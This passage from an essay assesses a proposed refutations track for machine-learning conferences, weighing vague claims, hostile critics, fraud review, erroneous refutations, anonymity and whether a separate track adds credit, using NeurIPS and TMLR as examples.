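*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds about 1.65*v*. After 100 generations, the variance is 100*v* under the first assumption and about 1.63*v* under the second. Someone who merely repeated the first experiment would confirm it. The useful criticism is that the experiment doesn't resemble the situation people are worried about.

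Some papers are too vague to refute. The proposal cites Carlini's complaint that InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private, came with no definition of "private." Critics can't show that an attack succeeds without a definition it violates, or attempt a replication without a specific claim to check, but they could still use a refutations track to explain why the missing definition matters.

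### Personal attacks and weak refutations

A track for criticism could attract people with grudges or encourage rival groups to attack each other. The proposal's rules on tone and substance would exclude the crudest submissions, and reviewed critiques and answers would be better than the disputes that already happen on social media, where nobody checks them. But the preference for influential targets would give critics a reason to pursue well-known people, and they could run a hostile campaign while keeping every paper polite.

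The proposal would also let the track examine "potentially fraudulent claims." This seems unwise, because conference reviewers can judge whether a table contradicts a paper's code, but they can't interview witnesses or establish intent. TMLR handles suspected misconduct through a separate procedure that can involve the author's employer. A refutations track would be safer if it also left misconduct to a separate procedure and judged only whether the claims were right.

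A refutation may also be wrong. The proposal cites the break of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, in which the attackers had to revise their claims because of errors in their experiments. Such a mistake would do more damage if a conference had already endorsed the refutation, since readers would have more reason to believe it. The proposal recommends strict review and perhaps several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. This would be difficult to fit into a conference's timetable, and TMLR's process seems better suited to it.

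The criticized authors are most likely to catch a mistake in a critique, and the proposal would give them a special role in the review. It does not settle what that role should be: in one place it describes them as helping to ensure quality, and in another it suggests a published response like those in journals. It also says that reviewers with ties to a criticized paper can block a refutation, and the paper's own authors have the closest ties. The sensible arrangement is to require their response, or at least an invitation to respond, and let neutral reviewers decide. The critics should then have a chance to answer, because the inventors may change their method or add a missing component, as Sabre's did.

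Anonymity is harder to arrange. If critics must give their names, a doctoral student may hesitate to challenge someone who could later review the student's papers or job application. The threats after the ICLR 2026 leak suggest that this danger is real. If critics stay anonymous, the criticized authors have to answer people they can't identify, though they already do this with ordinary reviewers. Double-blind review could remain the default, with exceptions when the evidence reveals who the critics are.

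### Whether a separate track adds credit

NeurIPS discussed the proposal for a refutations track at a 2025 panel, which it describes in *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. Its list of calls for 2026 includes reproducibility and position papers but no refutations track. The reproducibility track covers part of what Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues wanted. NeurIPS didn't mention their proposal when it announced that track, so the track may have come from MLRC's long growth rather than from the proposal.

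The most serious objection to a separate track is that it could lower the status of the work it is meant to help. An area chair with doubts about a refutation would have an easy excuse to reject it, by suggesting that it belongs in the other track. Employers might then see that track as a place for papers that couldn't get into the main one.

Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose authors submit 100 refutations a year to a main track, which accepts 25. The conference then opens a refutations track, and 60 of the 100 go there. It accepts half of them, or 30. The main track still accepts a quarter of the other 40, or 10. The total rises from 25 papers to 40, but the number in the main track falls from 25 to 10. If a paper in the new track is worth a fraction *w* of a main-track paper to its authors, they gain credit overall when

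10 + 30*w* > 25,

that is, when *w* is more than one half. If main-track reviewers also became stricter and accepted only 4 of the remaining 40, *w* would have to be more than 0.7.

The proposal is modeled on the old Datasets and Benchmarks track, which is a fairly encouraging precedent. NeurIPS created that track partly because researchers had too little incentive to work on datasets and benchmarks in the main track, and it grew consistently. Its successor shares the main track's proceedings, so *w* is probably high, although an employer may still care which track a paper was in. The comparison is weak in one respect, because other researchers need datasets and gladly cite them, while researchers whose paper is refuted have no such reason to promote the refutation.

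For the Reproducibility Challenge, the value of *w* is less clear. An accepted paper counts as a TMLR publication and is presented at NeurIPS, but it doesn't count as a NeurIPS paper. However, the track takes little away from the main track, because a journal has already accepted its papers. A team whose replication would interest NeurIPS reviewers can still submit it to NeurIPS first, and then to TMLR if NeurIPS rejects it.

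NeurIPS still formally allows papers about failures in its main track, and it created the Negative Results type for main-track papers in the same year that it added the reproducibility track. But it steers some papers about failures elsewhere, mainly to Evaluations & Datasets. If it adds a refutations track, it could reduce the risk by publishing that track's papers in the same proceedings and telling main-track area chairs not to reject a paper because another track exists.
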